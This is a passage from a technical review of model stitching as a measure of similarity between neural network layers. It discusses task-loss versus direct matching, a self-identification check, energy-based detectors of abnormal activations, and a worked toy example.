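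Unlike CKA, relative accuracy therefore does not guarantee that no other layer scores higher than the layer itself. Stitching a layer to itself can give 100%, but the formula allows another source to exceed that.

### Comparing the two objectives

In 2021, two groups independently took up stitching as a general way to compare layers. Csiszárik and colleagues used pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random initial weights. In their main experiments, they joined each layer of one network to the layer at the same position in the other. They used three convolutional architectures. Tiny-10 (a plain ten-layer network) and ResNet-20 (a residual network) were trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, and Inception V1 was trained to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrities' faces.

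Task loss matching brought ResNet-20 close to 100% relative accuracy at most depths, with a low of about 80% after the first convolutional layer. Direct matching did clearly worse, and its accuracy collapsed at several layers, though it worked fairly well in most of Tiny-10 and part of ResNet-20. It seems remarkable that direct matching worked at all, because the fit uses no information about how the receiver processes the activations.

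The difference between the objectives grew when the researchers restricted the stitching layer. In one experiment on Tiny-10, they allowed it to pass on only 4, 8 or 16 independent directions. Task loss matching did better at each limit, which suggests that the directions along which activations vary most are not always the ones the receiver needs. In another experiment, when they forced 80 to 90% of the layer's weights to zero, direct matching lost much of its accuracy, while task loss matching still produced a usable layer.

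Relative accuracy makes the results for faces look better than they are, because always giving the more common answer for each attribute already yields 87.6%. Between twins, relative accuracy was 98.7–99.98% with direct matching and 99.8–100.1% with task loss matching. When the source was trained on ImageNet instead of faces, it was 93.5–97.7% with direct matching and 97.0–99.8% with task loss matching. On a scale where the 87.6% baseline is 0% and the receiver's own accuracy is 100%, the lowest ImageNet result is about 47% for direct matching and 76% for task loss matching.

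The outcome of task loss matching also depends on where the fit starts. Csiszárik and colleagues started from the direct matching solution because random starts sometimes led to poor solutions. Li and colleagues had earlier run into a similar problem when fitting maps between networks, and limited themselves to the shallowest layers. A low score may therefore only mean that the fit failed, and Csiszárik and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds.

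Task loss matching does not always beat direct matching. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched together large vision models trained on different data in different ways. When they joined two of these models after the second of 24 layers, task loss matching from a random start gave 25.1% accuracy, compared with 49.4% for direct matching. They suggest that the training signal weakens as it passes back through so many frozen layers.

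Csiszárik and colleagues also tracked the activations during task loss matching on a layer of Tiny-10. As the stitched network's loss fell, the transformed activations moved away from the target representation. Some of this movement was inevitable because the fit started from the least-squares solution, and no affine map gets closer to the target than that, but CKA with the target also fell.

They then stitched a residual network to itself, starting from the identity map, and trained the map to lower the CKA between the transformed activations and the target while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy. For comparison, it averaged about 0.92 when they stitched twin residual networks. The receiver evidently stayed accurate on inputs whose geometry differed considerably from that of its usual activations.

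### Stitching networks with different training

Bansal and colleagues used task loss matching to ask how much a network's training affects what it learns. They first stitched together pairs of networks trained the same way from different random initializations, using residual networks of several widths and depths, a small convolutional network and a vision transformer. Stitching added at most about 3 percentage points of error, regardless of the layer at which they joined the networks. They called this property "stitching connectivity" and conjectured that it holds for almost all pairs of networks produced by the same ordinary training procedure.

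Bansal and colleagues also stitched self-supervised networks to networks trained on labels throughout. A self-supervised network learns from unlabelled images, for instance by giving two altered copies of the same photograph similar activations, and only a final linear classifier uses labels. Stitching added at most about 5 points of error. In a CIFAR-10 version of the experiment, it never added more than 3 points, while CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Bansal and colleagues took this to mean that the representations differed mainly in directions that don't matter for classification.

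Poor labels also did surprisingly little harm to early layers. Some source networks were trained only to tell animals from objects, and others were trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% or 50% of the labels random. The first half of their layers worked about as well in a standard network as that network's own first half. Layers from a source trained on entirely random labels worked less well.

The stitching layer might itself have done the learning. Bansal and colleagues tested this by using an untrained network with random weights as the source. The penalty was high at later layers, so an affine map could not make up for the missing features. At early layers the penalty was low even with the random source, so a good score at that depth is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. They also enlarged the convolution in the stitching layer from 1×1 to as much as 9×9, which let it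 combine neighbouring positions, but the error hardly changed.

When Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, the stitched network made fewer errors than the original. Early layers from a wider network, or from one trained for longer, had the same effect. Bansal and colleagues interpreted a stitching penalty of zero or below as a sign that the source's representation is at least as good as the one it replaces. On this reading, more data, width or training time produces better versions of the same representation. CKA could not support this claim, because it gives the same score in both directions and so cannot show which of two layers is better.

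A hybrid could score above the baseline just because it contains an extra layer trained on the task. The width experiment counts against this explanation. Stitching a wide source to a narrow receiver improved accuracy, but stitching a narrow source to a wide receiver did not, although both hybrids had a trained stitching layer.

Mai and colleagues later ran a more direct control, using a stitching layer more powerful than an affine map. They inserted the same kind of layer into each of the two original models, at the same depth and with the same training. The stitched models still did better than either original with the added layer, so the extra layer could not account for the whole gain.

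### From successful stitching to similar representations

Bansal and colleagues concluded that their results support the "Anna Karenina" scenario of shared representations. They reasoned that, because the receiver's weights are frozen, the stitched network can succeed only if the stitching layer outputs features the receiver can use. An affine map is too weak to create useful features from an uninformative source, as the results for the untrained network showed at later layers. The source must therefore already contain the necessary information, in a form close enough for an affine map to convert. If this holds at every depth and for networks trained very differently, those networks must have learned much the same thing.

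Csiszárik and colleagues drew a more limited conclusion. They called the layers of their twin networks "matchable" and functionally similar, but warned that high CKA and good stitching need not occur together.

The argument better supports the claim that the source contains usable information than the claim that the two representations are alike. *KLAS* (2026), a method that combines parts of different networks to balance accuracy against the amount of computation, relies on the first claim. It takes high functional similarity to imply that the source has enough information for the task, even if its geometry differs from the target's. The second claim also requires assuming that a receiver performs well only on activations like those it normally gets. Balogh and Jelasity dispute that assumption, and other critics have shown that stitching can succeed between networks that rely on different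 information.

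## The test in which a layer is often not most similar to itself

When Bansal et al. and Csiszárik et al. stitched twin networks together, they mostly joined each layer to the layer at the same position in the other network, and the hybrids worked well. But this suggests that the two layers match only if other layers would do worse in the same place.

### Stitching every layer to every other

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tried the other combinations. They used residual networks with four stages, small enough to compare exhaustively. Giving each stage either one or two blocks yields 2⁴ = 16 architectures, between ten and eighteen layers deep. They trained all sixteen on CIFAR-10 to above 90% accuracy. For each of the 256 ordered pairs, they stitched every block of the source network to every block of the receiver. Where the grids of activations differed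 in size, the stitching layer also resized the source's grid. They trained each stitching layer on the task for four epochs (passes through the training images).

They expected each source layer to stitch well to one receiver layer, or a few neighbouring ones, and clearly worse to the rest. This would fit the common view that every layer discards some detail, so distant layers hold different information.

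A source layer worked well at its own depth and at every shallower depth, with accuracy near 90%. When the networks differed in length, the result depended on relative depth. Layer *i* of a network with *I* layers stitched well into position *j* of a network with *J* layers whenever *j*/*J* ≤ *i*/*I*. For example, the sixth layer of an eight-layer network should work at any of the first three positions in a four-layer one. Accuracy was lower when the source layer was shallower than the position it was stitched into. The same pattern appeared between residual networks of 18 and 34 layers, and it agrees with Lenc and Vedaldi's results for a relative of AlexNet.

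The stitching layers might have been powerful enough to solve the task themselves. Hernandez and colleagues checked this with untrained networks, whose random weights gave about 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. Stitching to or from these networks mostly gave low accuracy, except at the first and last layers. The first layers of an untrained source stitched well into the first layers of a trained receiver, because the stitching layer could easily undo so little random processing. The last layers of a trained source could also stitch well into the last layers of an untrained receiver.

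Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations for the main result. The first is about the information in late layers. These layers may still hold most of the detail in the image, contrary to the common view, or they may hold little besides the class, in which case the class is all the stitching layer needs to pass on. The second, which they called the hacking hypothesis, is that the stitching layer produces activations that are quite unlike those the receiver normally gets but still lead to the right answer. Both explanations could hold, because the first is about what the source contains and the second is about the form in which the receiver gets it.

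Hernandez and colleagues tested the second explanation by fitting another set of stitching layers to reproduce the receiver's usual activations. If hacking were the cause, the outputs of the maps trained on the task should have been many orders of magnitude farther from those activations. They usually were farther away, but in one group of stitches the average squared error was only about three times as large, and Hernandez and colleagues concluded that the result was inconclusive. The maps fitted to the activations did not reach high accuracy on the task, even after thirty epochs instead of four. The researchers also stitched intermediate layers back to the input to turn activations into images, but the only clear pattern they saw was a loss of detail with depth.

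These results are consistent with those of Bansal and colleagues, who stitched only corresponding layers and also found high accuracy, but they make that accuracy much weaker evidence that corresponding layers match.

### Can an index find the layer itself?

Balogh and Jelasity turned this concern into a test with a definite score. Their ten residual networks averaged 93.57% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, and their ten vision transformers averaged 88.86%. (The transformers learned from CIFAR-5M, a large set of synthetic images made to resemble CIFAR-10.)

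For the check within a network, each network was stitched to itself in every combination of blocks. Sending block 3's activations to the position after block 5 skips blocks 4 and 5. Sending block 5's activations to the position after block 3 makes the signal pass through blocks 4 and 5 twice. Stitching a block to its own position only adds the stitching layer.

Every stitching layer started from the direct matching solution. For task loss matching, Balogh and Jelasity then trained the layer for 30 epochs on the true labels. They measured relative accuracy on the test images and counted how often the correct layer was the most similar by each index.

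The results include two measures based on direct matching. The functional measure is the relative accuracy of the stitched network, as for task loss matching. The structural measure is only the distance between the mapped activations and the target representation, computed without running the receiver.

| Index | Same network: residual | Same network: transformer | Between networks: residual | Between networks: transformer |
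|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, structural | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Direct matching, functional | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Guessing | 12.50% | 8.33% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

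Task loss matching rated 51 of the 80 residual blocks and 29 of the 120 transformer blocks as most similar to themselves. For the remaining 120 of the 200 blocks, it rated another layer in the same network as most similar. Every other index matched all 200 blocks to themselves.

Training on the task must have caused these failures, because the stitching layers started from the direct matching solution, which passes the check. When a layer is joined to itself, that solution leaves the activations essentially unchanged, and relative accuracy is 100%. Over the next 30 epochs, the accuracy from some other source layers came to equal or exceed the accuracy from the layer itself. Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failures to stitching layers that learn to produce activations the receiver would never normally get.

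Task loss matching also did badly between networks. On residual networks it found the corresponding layer more often than guessing, but far less often than CKA. On transformers it was barely better than guessing. Functional direct matching uses the same kind of map and the same scoring, and differs only in its training objective. It was almost twice as accurate as task loss matching on residual networks, so the objective seems to be largely responsible for the poor accuracy there. This advantage nearly disappeared on transformers.

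None of the indices did well between transformers, and even CKA found only about a third of the corresponding layers. The architecture alone can't explain this, because linear CKA and PWCCA both did well on the translation encoders that Kornblith and colleagues tested, which were also transformers. Here PWCCA scored exactly at chance, as would an index that always chose the same layer, since it would be right once for each pair of networks. Differences in layer width can't explain PWCCA's failure, because the blocks of these transformers all produce 192 numbers per token.

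### A small network that fails the check

A layer can perform another layer's function better than that layer does. Consider a network with two layers of one neuron each. Its inputs are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the correct label is 1 for −2 and 2, and 0 for the rest. Layer 1 passes its input on unchanged, layer 2 takes the absolute value, and the network outputs 1 if the result is below 1 and 0 otherwise.

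| Input | Correct label | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| −2 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The network gets only −4 and 4 right, or two inputs out of five.

Stitching layer 1 to itself inserts an affine map *ax* + *b* between the two layers. The output is then 1 when |*ax* + *b*| < 1, which holds for a single interval of inputs unless *a* is zero. Any interval that contains both −2 and 2 also contains 0, so no choice of *a* and *b* gets all five inputs right. The best possible result is four right, which the map *x*/3 achieves by getting only 0 wrong. Setting *a* to zero does worse because every input then gets the same output.

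Next, we put layer 2's activations in layer 1's place. These activations are |*x*|, which is 2 for both inputs that should get the label 1. The map |*x*| − 2 turns the five activations into 2, 0, −2, 0 and 2. Layer 2 takes the absolute value again, giving 2, 0, 2, 0 and 2. Only the inputs −2 and 2 give values below 1, so all five answers are correct.

The same calculation for layer 2's position, where only the threshold follows the map, completes the grid of relative accuracies:

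| Source | In layer 1's place | In layer 2's place |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4/2 = 200% | 3/2 = 150% |
| Layer 2 | 5/2 = 250% | 4/2 = 200% |

Task loss matching rates layer 2 as more similar to layer 1 than layer 1 is to itself. Each score comes from the best affine map available, so a poor fit does not explain this result. The grid of scores also has the pattern that Hernandez and colleagues found, in which the score is highest when a deep source is put in a shallow position and lowest when a layer is skipped.

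Layer 2 scores best because the signal passes through it twice. Taking the absolute value once folds the number line once, so a threshold can then pick out only one interval around the fold. Folding twice lets the network pick out two separate intervals, as the labels require. Real networks also gain depth from this kind of stitching. If the activations of the last of eight residual blocks are fed back in after the first block, the signal passes through fifteen blocks. The extra processing may help with the task, but it has nothing to do with whether the first and last blocks are alike.

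Direct matching gives a different result on the toy network. When layer 1 is joined to itself, direct matching finds the identity map, so relative accuracy is 100%. When layer 2 takes layer 1's place, the map has to predict *x* from |*x*|. Positive and negative inputs cancel, so the best fit is a constant 0. The stitched network then outputs 1 for every input and gets two right by luck, so its relative accuracy is also 100%. The structural version separates the two cases, since the squared gaps add up to 0 for layer 1 and 40 for layer 2. In general, another layer can score above 100% under functional direct matching. The method's perfect score on Balogh and Jelasity's networks was therefore an experimental result, unlike the perfect scores of the structural indices, which follow from their formulas.

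The toy network exaggerates the room for improvement, because it is wrong on most of its inputs. No stitched network can beat a network that is right on every input. At the average accuracies Balogh and Jelasity report, relative accuracy could reach at most about 107% for the residual networks and 113% for the transformers. The transformers left more room for improvement and also failed the test more often, but two architectures are too few to establish a connection.

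### How close the scores are

An identification score depends only on which layer ranks first, so a narrow miss counts the same as a wide one. Balogh and Jelasity report a full grid of 64 task loss matching scores for the residual architecture, to two decimal places, and many are nearly equal.

All eight scores for a layer joined to itself are 1.00. When a later layer's activations replace an earlier layer's, all 28 scores are between 0.97 and 1.00, and the last block's activations score 1.00 in every position. In the other direction, scores fall as the layers get farther apart, down to 0.40 when the first block's activations go straight to the final classifier.

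For each of the eight positions, at least one other source also has a relative accuracy that rounds to 1.00, so the top rank depends on the third decimal place. If a receiver gets about 9,357 of the 10,000 test images right, one more correct image adds only about 0.01 percentage points to relative accuracy, so a handful of images could change the ranking.

The layer itself seems to have a slight advantage. If we broke the ties in this grid at random, it would come first about 36% of the time when we looked for the best source for each position, and about 54% when we looked for the best position for each source. The actual rate over ten networks was 63.75%.

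At least for residual networks, then, task loss matching can hardly tell a layer from the ones after it. That is more accurate than saying it finds other layers more similar to a layer than the layer itself, which is a little misleading. If we accepted any layer scoring within one percentage point of the best, every layer in the grid would pass the check, but at least one wrong layer would too at each position. The near-ties make the failure look less absurd, but an index that gives the first and last blocks of a network the same score is still not much use for telling layers apart.

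Balogh and Jelasity show the transformers' scores only as a colour map, so it is harder to judge how much near-ties contribute to the much lower rate of 24.17%.

High scores between distant layers also occur with larger images. Balogh and Jelasity stitched a vision transformer trained on ImageNet to itself and found such scores after just five epochs of training. To check whether resizing the grids of activations might have distorted the results in residual networks, they built a version in which every grid had the same size, and distant layers still stitched well.

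### Is the self-check fair?

This check can provide evidence against functional indices, but the formulas of structural indices guarantee that they pass, so passing is almost no evidence in their favour. Even a useless index that returned 1 for identical activations and 0 for everything else would score 100%. PWCCA, for example, identified every layer within a network but did no better than guessing between networks. The comparison between networks is more informative about structural indices because they can fail it.

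Requiring a layer to be most similar to itself can be reasonable even if some indices meet the requirement automatically, but a defender of stitching can question whether it should apply to functional indices. Bansal and colleagues used stitching to judge the quality of a representation, not its distance from another. On this view, a layer's score against itself is a reference point and need not be the maximum. A later layer's representation has already been processed further, so it's not surprising that the receiver can sometimes perform better with it.

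Mai and colleagues have the clearest evidence that higher scores can reflect a real advantage. They studied two large vision models: DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, which was trained on images with text. As a control, they added a stitching layer to each original model, which also lets us compare a receiver's own layer with the other model's layer at the same depth. On a satellite-image task, with the stitching layer placed after the sixth of 24 layers, SigLIP2's later layers reached 50.5% accuracy using SigLIP2's own activations and 59.8% using DINOv2's.

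Their main table allows 22 such comparisons, across three classification tasks and one in which the model labels each part of an image. The other model's layer scored higher in 20 of them. If these scores measured similarity, DINOv2's layers would usually be more similar to SigLIP2's than SigLIP2's own layers are, and vice versa. Mai and colleagues instead conclude that the two models have complementary strengths, which stitching can combine. When the source was CLIP, which did worse than the other models in their tests, the stitched model could not match the stronger receiver. Better sources gave higher scores, as we would expect from a measure of usefulness.

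This defence works for stitching as a measure of usefulness, but it means dropping the claim that the score measures similarity. The self-check requires only that nothing be more similar to a thing than the thing itself, which is true of similarity in the ordinary sense. Yet Csiszárik and colleagues, and many after them, call the stitching score "functional similarity".

Bansal and colleagues infer from good stitching that networks trained in different ways learn versions of the same representation. If we applied that reasoning inside a single residual network, the last block's perfect scores would imply that it holds a version of every earlier block's representation. That might be true in the weak sense that the last block contains what the receiver needs to name the class, but it is much harder to believe that the blocks represent images in the same way. Comparing only layers at the same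 depth avoids this result, but it also hides the evidence that a good score is not specific to that depth.

One possible fix is to keep the functional approach but change the score. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) measures how closely the stitched network's class probabilities agree with those of the receiver's own network on each image. The receiver's own network agrees with itself perfectly, so no other source can score higher. However, correcting the receiver's mistakes now lowers a stitched network's score.

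On the toy network, this change removes the paradox but leaves layers 1 and 2 tied. The stitched network now has to output 1 only for the input 0, as the original network does. Layer 1 can do this with the identity map, and so can layer 2 in layer 1's place, because taking the absolute value twice gives the same result as taking it once. Both stitched networks agree with the original on all five inputs, even though layer 2 has lost the sign of *x*, which layer 1 keeps. An agreement score can therefore stop another layer from scoring higher than the layer itself and still fail to distinguish the two.

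There may be no neutral way to decide which behaviour is correct. Athanasiadis and colleagues say that their own checks rest on "intuitive expectations" and that there is no "oracle" notion of functional similarity to test them against. The self-check also rests on an intuition, that a layer should be most similar to itself, but this assumes much less than most such intuitions. Someone who rejects it can still use the stitching score, but should probably describe it as a measure of compatibility or usefulness rather than similarity.

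Balogh and Jelasity still see one use for task loss matching. They argue that a low score is evidence against functional similarity, because training should have found a working map if one existed. This argument holds only if training succeeds, and training from a random start sometimes fails.

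## Why training on the task produces abnormal activations

Balogh and Jelasity found that their stitching layers passed the self-check before training on the task but often failed it afterwards. They attribute the failures to the task loss, which depends only on the receiver's outputs. It therefore rewards any activations that lead to the right output, including ones the receiver never gets from its own earlier layers.

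Hernandez and colleagues had considered the same idea, which they called hacking, but their test, which measured how far the mapped activations lay from the usual ones, was inconclusive. Distance is a crude guide to abnormality because activations vary more in some directions than in others, so a small change in a direction where they hardly vary may be more abnormal than a large change in a direction where they vary a lot. Balogh and Jelasity instead trained networks to recognise abnormal activations, which they call out-of-distribution.

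### Leaving the identity map

The effect is clearest in self-stitching, where the map starts as the identity. Training on the task still moved some maps far enough to make the activations look abnormal.

One reason is that cross-entropy keeps falling after the answer is right. Suppose there are two classes and the network scores the correct one 3 higher than the other. The loss is log(1 + *e*⁻³), or about 0.049. If the gap grows to 6, the loss drops to about 0.002, although the predicted class is the same. A map that exaggerates the differences between classes can therefore lower the loss, and the loss has no term that penalizes abnormal activations.

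Part of the self-check failure may also come from training on the true labels, as Balogh and Jelasity did. If they had trained the stitched network to imitate the receiver's own network, as Csiszárik and colleagues mostly did, the identity map would already have been optimal. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the class scores is the network's probabilities minus the target probabilities. With the receiver's outputs as targets, this difference is zero for every image at the identity map.

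Imitation offers less protection when the source is a different layer, since there may be no map that reproduces the target. Athanasiadis and colleagues say both versions of the task loss may be too "forgiving", because training with either can exploit irregularities in how the receiver makes its decisions.

Some of the movement may also be accidental. Balogh and Jelasity trained the stitching layers at a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the networks' own final learning rate. Their optimiser, Adam, rescales its steps, so even small gradients can change the weights noticeably, and a stitching layer could drift in directions that barely affect the loss.

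### A detector for each layer

The detectors use a method that Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, developed for spotting unfamiliar images. It takes a classifier's raw class scores, called logits, and combines them into one number, the energy:

energy(*a*) = −log Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ(*a*))

Here *a* is the detector's input and *f*ⱼ(*a*) is its logit for class *j*. With ten classes, one logit of 12 and nine of 0 give an energy of about −12. If all ten logits are 0, the energy is −log 10, or about −2.3. Low energy therefore means at least one class has a high logit, which is more typical of familiar inputs.

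The classifier's confidence is a less useful signal than the energy, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 10. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was almost equally confident about a CIFAR-10 image (1.0) and a photograph of a house number (0.99), but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

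Balogh and Jelasity applied this method to activations. For each layer they wanted to test, they trained a separate detector in two stages.

First, they ran training images through the frozen network up to that layer and trained the detector to classify the resulting activations. This taught it what the layer's normal activations look like for each class. The detector was a complete residual network or vision transformer, modified slightly to take activations as input.

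Next, they tuned the detector to separate the energies of normal and abnormal activations. The normal ones came from the synthetic CIFAR-5M images. The abnormal ones came from running a collection of 300,000 unrelated images through the same frozen layers. To the usual classification loss they added, with a weight of 0.1, the penalty

max(0, energy(*a*ᵢₙ) + 25)² + max(0, −7 − energy(*a*ₒᵤₜ))²

where *a*ᵢₙ is a normal activation and *a*ₒᵤₜ an abnormal one. The penalty disappears once normal energies are below −25 and abnormal ones above −7. Tuning of this kind makes a large difference. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also let through 33% of unfamiliar ones on average. After tuning, it let through 3.3%.

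Finally, Balogh and Jelasity fed the detector two sets of activations from ordinary CIFAR-10 images: the target representation and the output of the stitching layer. They summarised the difference in energy with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen target one. A value of 0.5 means the energies do not distinguish the two sets, and 1 means every stitched activation has a higher energy than every target one.

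### What the detectors found

Task loss matching produced mostly abnormal activations in both architectures. For self-stitched residual networks, Balogh and Jelasity give all 64 AUROC values alongside the relative accuracies. The AUROC is at least 0.90 for 37 pairs of blocks and at least 0.99 for 22. Some of the pairs are:

| Source block | Position where it enters | Relative accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
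| 1 | After block 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 2 | After block 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 3 | After block 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 8 | After block 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | After block 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 6 | After block 6 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 8 | After block 7 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | After block 8 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

The last block's activations can replace the first block's with no visible loss of accuracy, yet the detector can separate them perfectly from the activations the receiver normally gets. Balogh and Jelasity describe the only exceptions to this general pattern as early layers joined to themselves or, between networks, to their counterparts. That is slightly too strong, since block 5's activations, for instance, also look normal in block 4's place, as do block 2's in block 1's place.

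Even corresponding layers often ended up with abnormal activations, both in the transformers and near the end of the residual networks. When block 6 was joined to itself, the AUROC was 0.89, even though training started from the identity map. The relative accuracy was still 1.00, so the shift in activations brought no visible benefit on the test images.

The AUROC of 0.10 in the table means that the stitched activation had the lower energy in 90% of comparisons, so the two sets are still quite easy to tell apart. Block 8 has already processed the image further than block 7, and its activations may be separated by class more sharply than block 7's ever are. The detector would rate such activations as more normal than block 7's own. An AUROC far below 0.5 is therefore a sign of a shift, although a detector that flags only high energy would miss it.

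With direct matching, by contrast, the detector classified the mapped activations as normal whenever relative accuracy was high. This is desirable in a similarity index, but it is partly expected, because direct matching fits the map to the normal activations.

### Two controls

At the first block's position, the AUROC rises from 0.53 for block 2 to 1.00 for block 3 and every later block. The first two blocks produce grids of the same size, but the later blocks produce smaller grids that have to be enlarged before stitching. The enlargement itself might make the activations look abnormal.

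Results from a residual network whose activation grids are all the same size count against resizing as the cause of the abnormal activations. Balogh and Jelasity made this network by removing the pooling that shrinks the grids, then trained new detectors for every layer. After task loss matching between distant layers, the detectors still classified the activations as abnormal, while direct matching again reached high accuracies with normal-looking activations. The results from transformers, which need no resizing, support the same conclusion.

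The other control, the vision transformer trained on ImageNet, is weaker evidence. It shows that misleading scores also occur on a harder task with a thousand classes, but Balogh and Jelasity report no detector results for it, so we can't tell whether abnormal activations accompany those scores.

### Cause or by-product?

The detectors show that abnormal activations often accompany misleading scores. Balogh and Jelasity say these activations cause the checks to fail. The comparison with direct matching gives this some support, since high scores between distant layers appear together with abnormal activations after training on the task. But training changes the whole map, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the abnormal activations.

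The grid of 64 pairs allows a rough test of the link. The AUROC is at least 0.90 in 18 of the 28 pairs where the source is deeper than the position it enters, and in 19 of the 28 where it is shallower. Abnormal activations are thus about equally common in both directions, so something other than abnormality must explain why stitching achieves high accuracy so much more often with a deeper source.

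A different layer can also nearly match the layer itself without abnormal activations. Block 2 in place of block 1 and block 3 in place of block 2 both have a relative accuracy that rounds to 1.00, with AUROCs of only 0.53 and 0.59. Since a handful of images can decide the self-check, some failures probably involve neighbouring layers whose activations look ordinary.

The explanation fits distant layers better. In all ten pairs where the source is at least four blocks deeper than the position it enters, the AUROC is at least 0.96 and the relative accuracy at least 0.97. But even for these pairs, the abnormality might be a by-product. A late block has probably discarded much of the visual detail in an early block's activations, and an affine map cannot restore it. If so, every map from that source would produce abnormal activations, however we fitted it. The high relative accuracy would then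 depend on whether the late block still represents the class and whether the receiver can predict the class from activations that lack the usual detail.

Balogh and Jelasity's word for what the stitching layer does to the receiver, "fool", is a little misleading. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* applies a standard result, the data processing inequality, which implies that a fixed map cannot add information about the label that the source lacks. If a stitched network classifies new images correctly, the source must therefore contain information about their classes, though the receiver may get that information in an abnormal form.

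A more direct test would train the map on the task while penalising abnormal activations. If the scores between distant layers then fell, that would be good evidence that those scores had depended on abnormal activations. Some newer stitching objectives come close to this. Another test would move the stitched activations to the nearest normal ones before passing them on, and measure how much accuracy remains.

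### Harmless and harmful shifts

A detector can also flag a shift that makes no difference to the receiver. Suppose the next layer multiplies two activations by the weights (2, 5) and adds the results. The activations (3, 1) give 11, and so do (8, −1), since 2·8 + 5·(−1) = 11. If the second neuron is never negative on ordinary images, a good detector should flag (8, −1), even though the rest of the network receives the same number as it would from (3, 1).

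*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in experiments that edit a network's activations to find out what they represent. It shows that common editing methods often produce activations outside the normal range, and it distinguishes harmless shifts from "pernicious" ones. A shift along directions that later layers ignore, as in the example above, is harmless to claims about the network's overall computation. A shift is pernicious if it affects the output by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal data.

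Grant and colleagues illustrate hidden pathways with a small circuit of three units, which answers "A" if the units' total activation is positive. On normal examples of class A, only the first or second unit is active. They then take two examples of class B and add the average difference between the two classes to the activations. The answer changes to "A" for both examples, but for one of them only the third unit is active, which is inactive on all the normal data. If we looked only at the answer, we might conclude that the edit had reproduced the way the circuit normally recognises class A.

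The same distinction applies to stitching. If a shift lies only in directions that have no effect on the receiver, the receiver does its usual computation, and a high stitching score is good evidence that the source can stand in for the target. If the score relies on a hidden pathway, it is weak evidence that the source can serve the target's usual purpose. An AUROC cannot separate these cases. It also doesn't measure the size of a shift, since a tiny difference in energy gives an AUROC of 1 if it is consistent enough.

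Balogh and Jelasity's detectors may be more sensitive than the receivers. Balogh and Jelasity first tried detectors with only as many layers as the network has after the cut. These could classify the activations but were very poor at spotting abnormal ones at deeper layers, so they were replaced with full-sized networks. A late receiver may therefore miss some differences that a full-sized detector picks up. Block 6 joined to itself could be an example, since its AUROC is high but its accuracy is unchanged.

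Whether that makes the shift harmless depends on the claim. The shift need not matter if the question is only whether the source contains usable information. But even a shift the receiver ignores is a difference between the two representations, so it matters to a claim that they are alike. Grant and colleagues also stress that harm depends on the claim, and they have no general method for deciding which shifts are harmful. They suggest checking which units become active. The same check could be run on a stitched network to see whether it uses parts of the receiver that are normally silent.

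### Running layers twice

Another possible explanation is that the signal gets extra processing when it passes through some layers twice, as it did in the toy network. Recent work on repeating layers in trained networks, without a stitching layer, suggests that a second pass sometimes helps.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that repeating layers 18 to 22 of the language model Qwen3-8B raised accuracy on part of a multi-subject test. Accuracy collapsed when the repeated block spanned the boundary around layer 6, where the activations change sharply. *Inference-Path Optimization via Circuit Duplication in Frozen Visual Transformers* (2026) reports that repeating layers of a frozen vision model improved its classification of marine species, and describes the reason as unclear.

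Such gains do not seem to be typical. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), repeating four middle layers increased accuracy on a simple reasoning task up to twofold for language models that had gained layers during training, but rarely helped a model trained in the ordinary way. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found that simple repetition systematically degraded performance, consistent with activations drifting away from their normal range. In that setting, abnormal activations appear to hurt performance. A stitching layer trained on the task might prevent this by converting the activations into a form the repeated layers can process.

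A fitted map can also improve accuracy when no layer runs twice. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched a model to itself at the same layer, and its accuracy rose. The number of independent directions in the receiver's next activations also changed, which they took as a sign that the stitching layer does some processing of its own. They suspect that stitching succeeds largely when the source's activations already form well-separated clusters by class. This would help explain why deeper sources do so well, since the later layers of a classifier tend to cluster images this way.

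In Balogh and Jelasity's residual networks, any benefit from a second pass must be small, because none of the 64 relative accuracies rounds to more than 1.00. Repetition mostly seems harmless. But even a tiny gain could make a deeper layer score higher than the layer itself, so extra processing may explain some failures of the self-check, though it cannot explain most of a score near 1.00.

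## Networks that use different information can still be stitched

Successful stitching shows that the source contains information about the classes, but Bansal and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that the two networks have learned much the same thing. This doesn't follow if networks can reach the same answers from different evidence. For example, one network might recognise birds by shape and another by plumage. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Smith and Marcu (2024) argued that stitching cannot tell such networks apart, and Smith and colleagues developed the argument a year later with networks they had trained to rely on different features.

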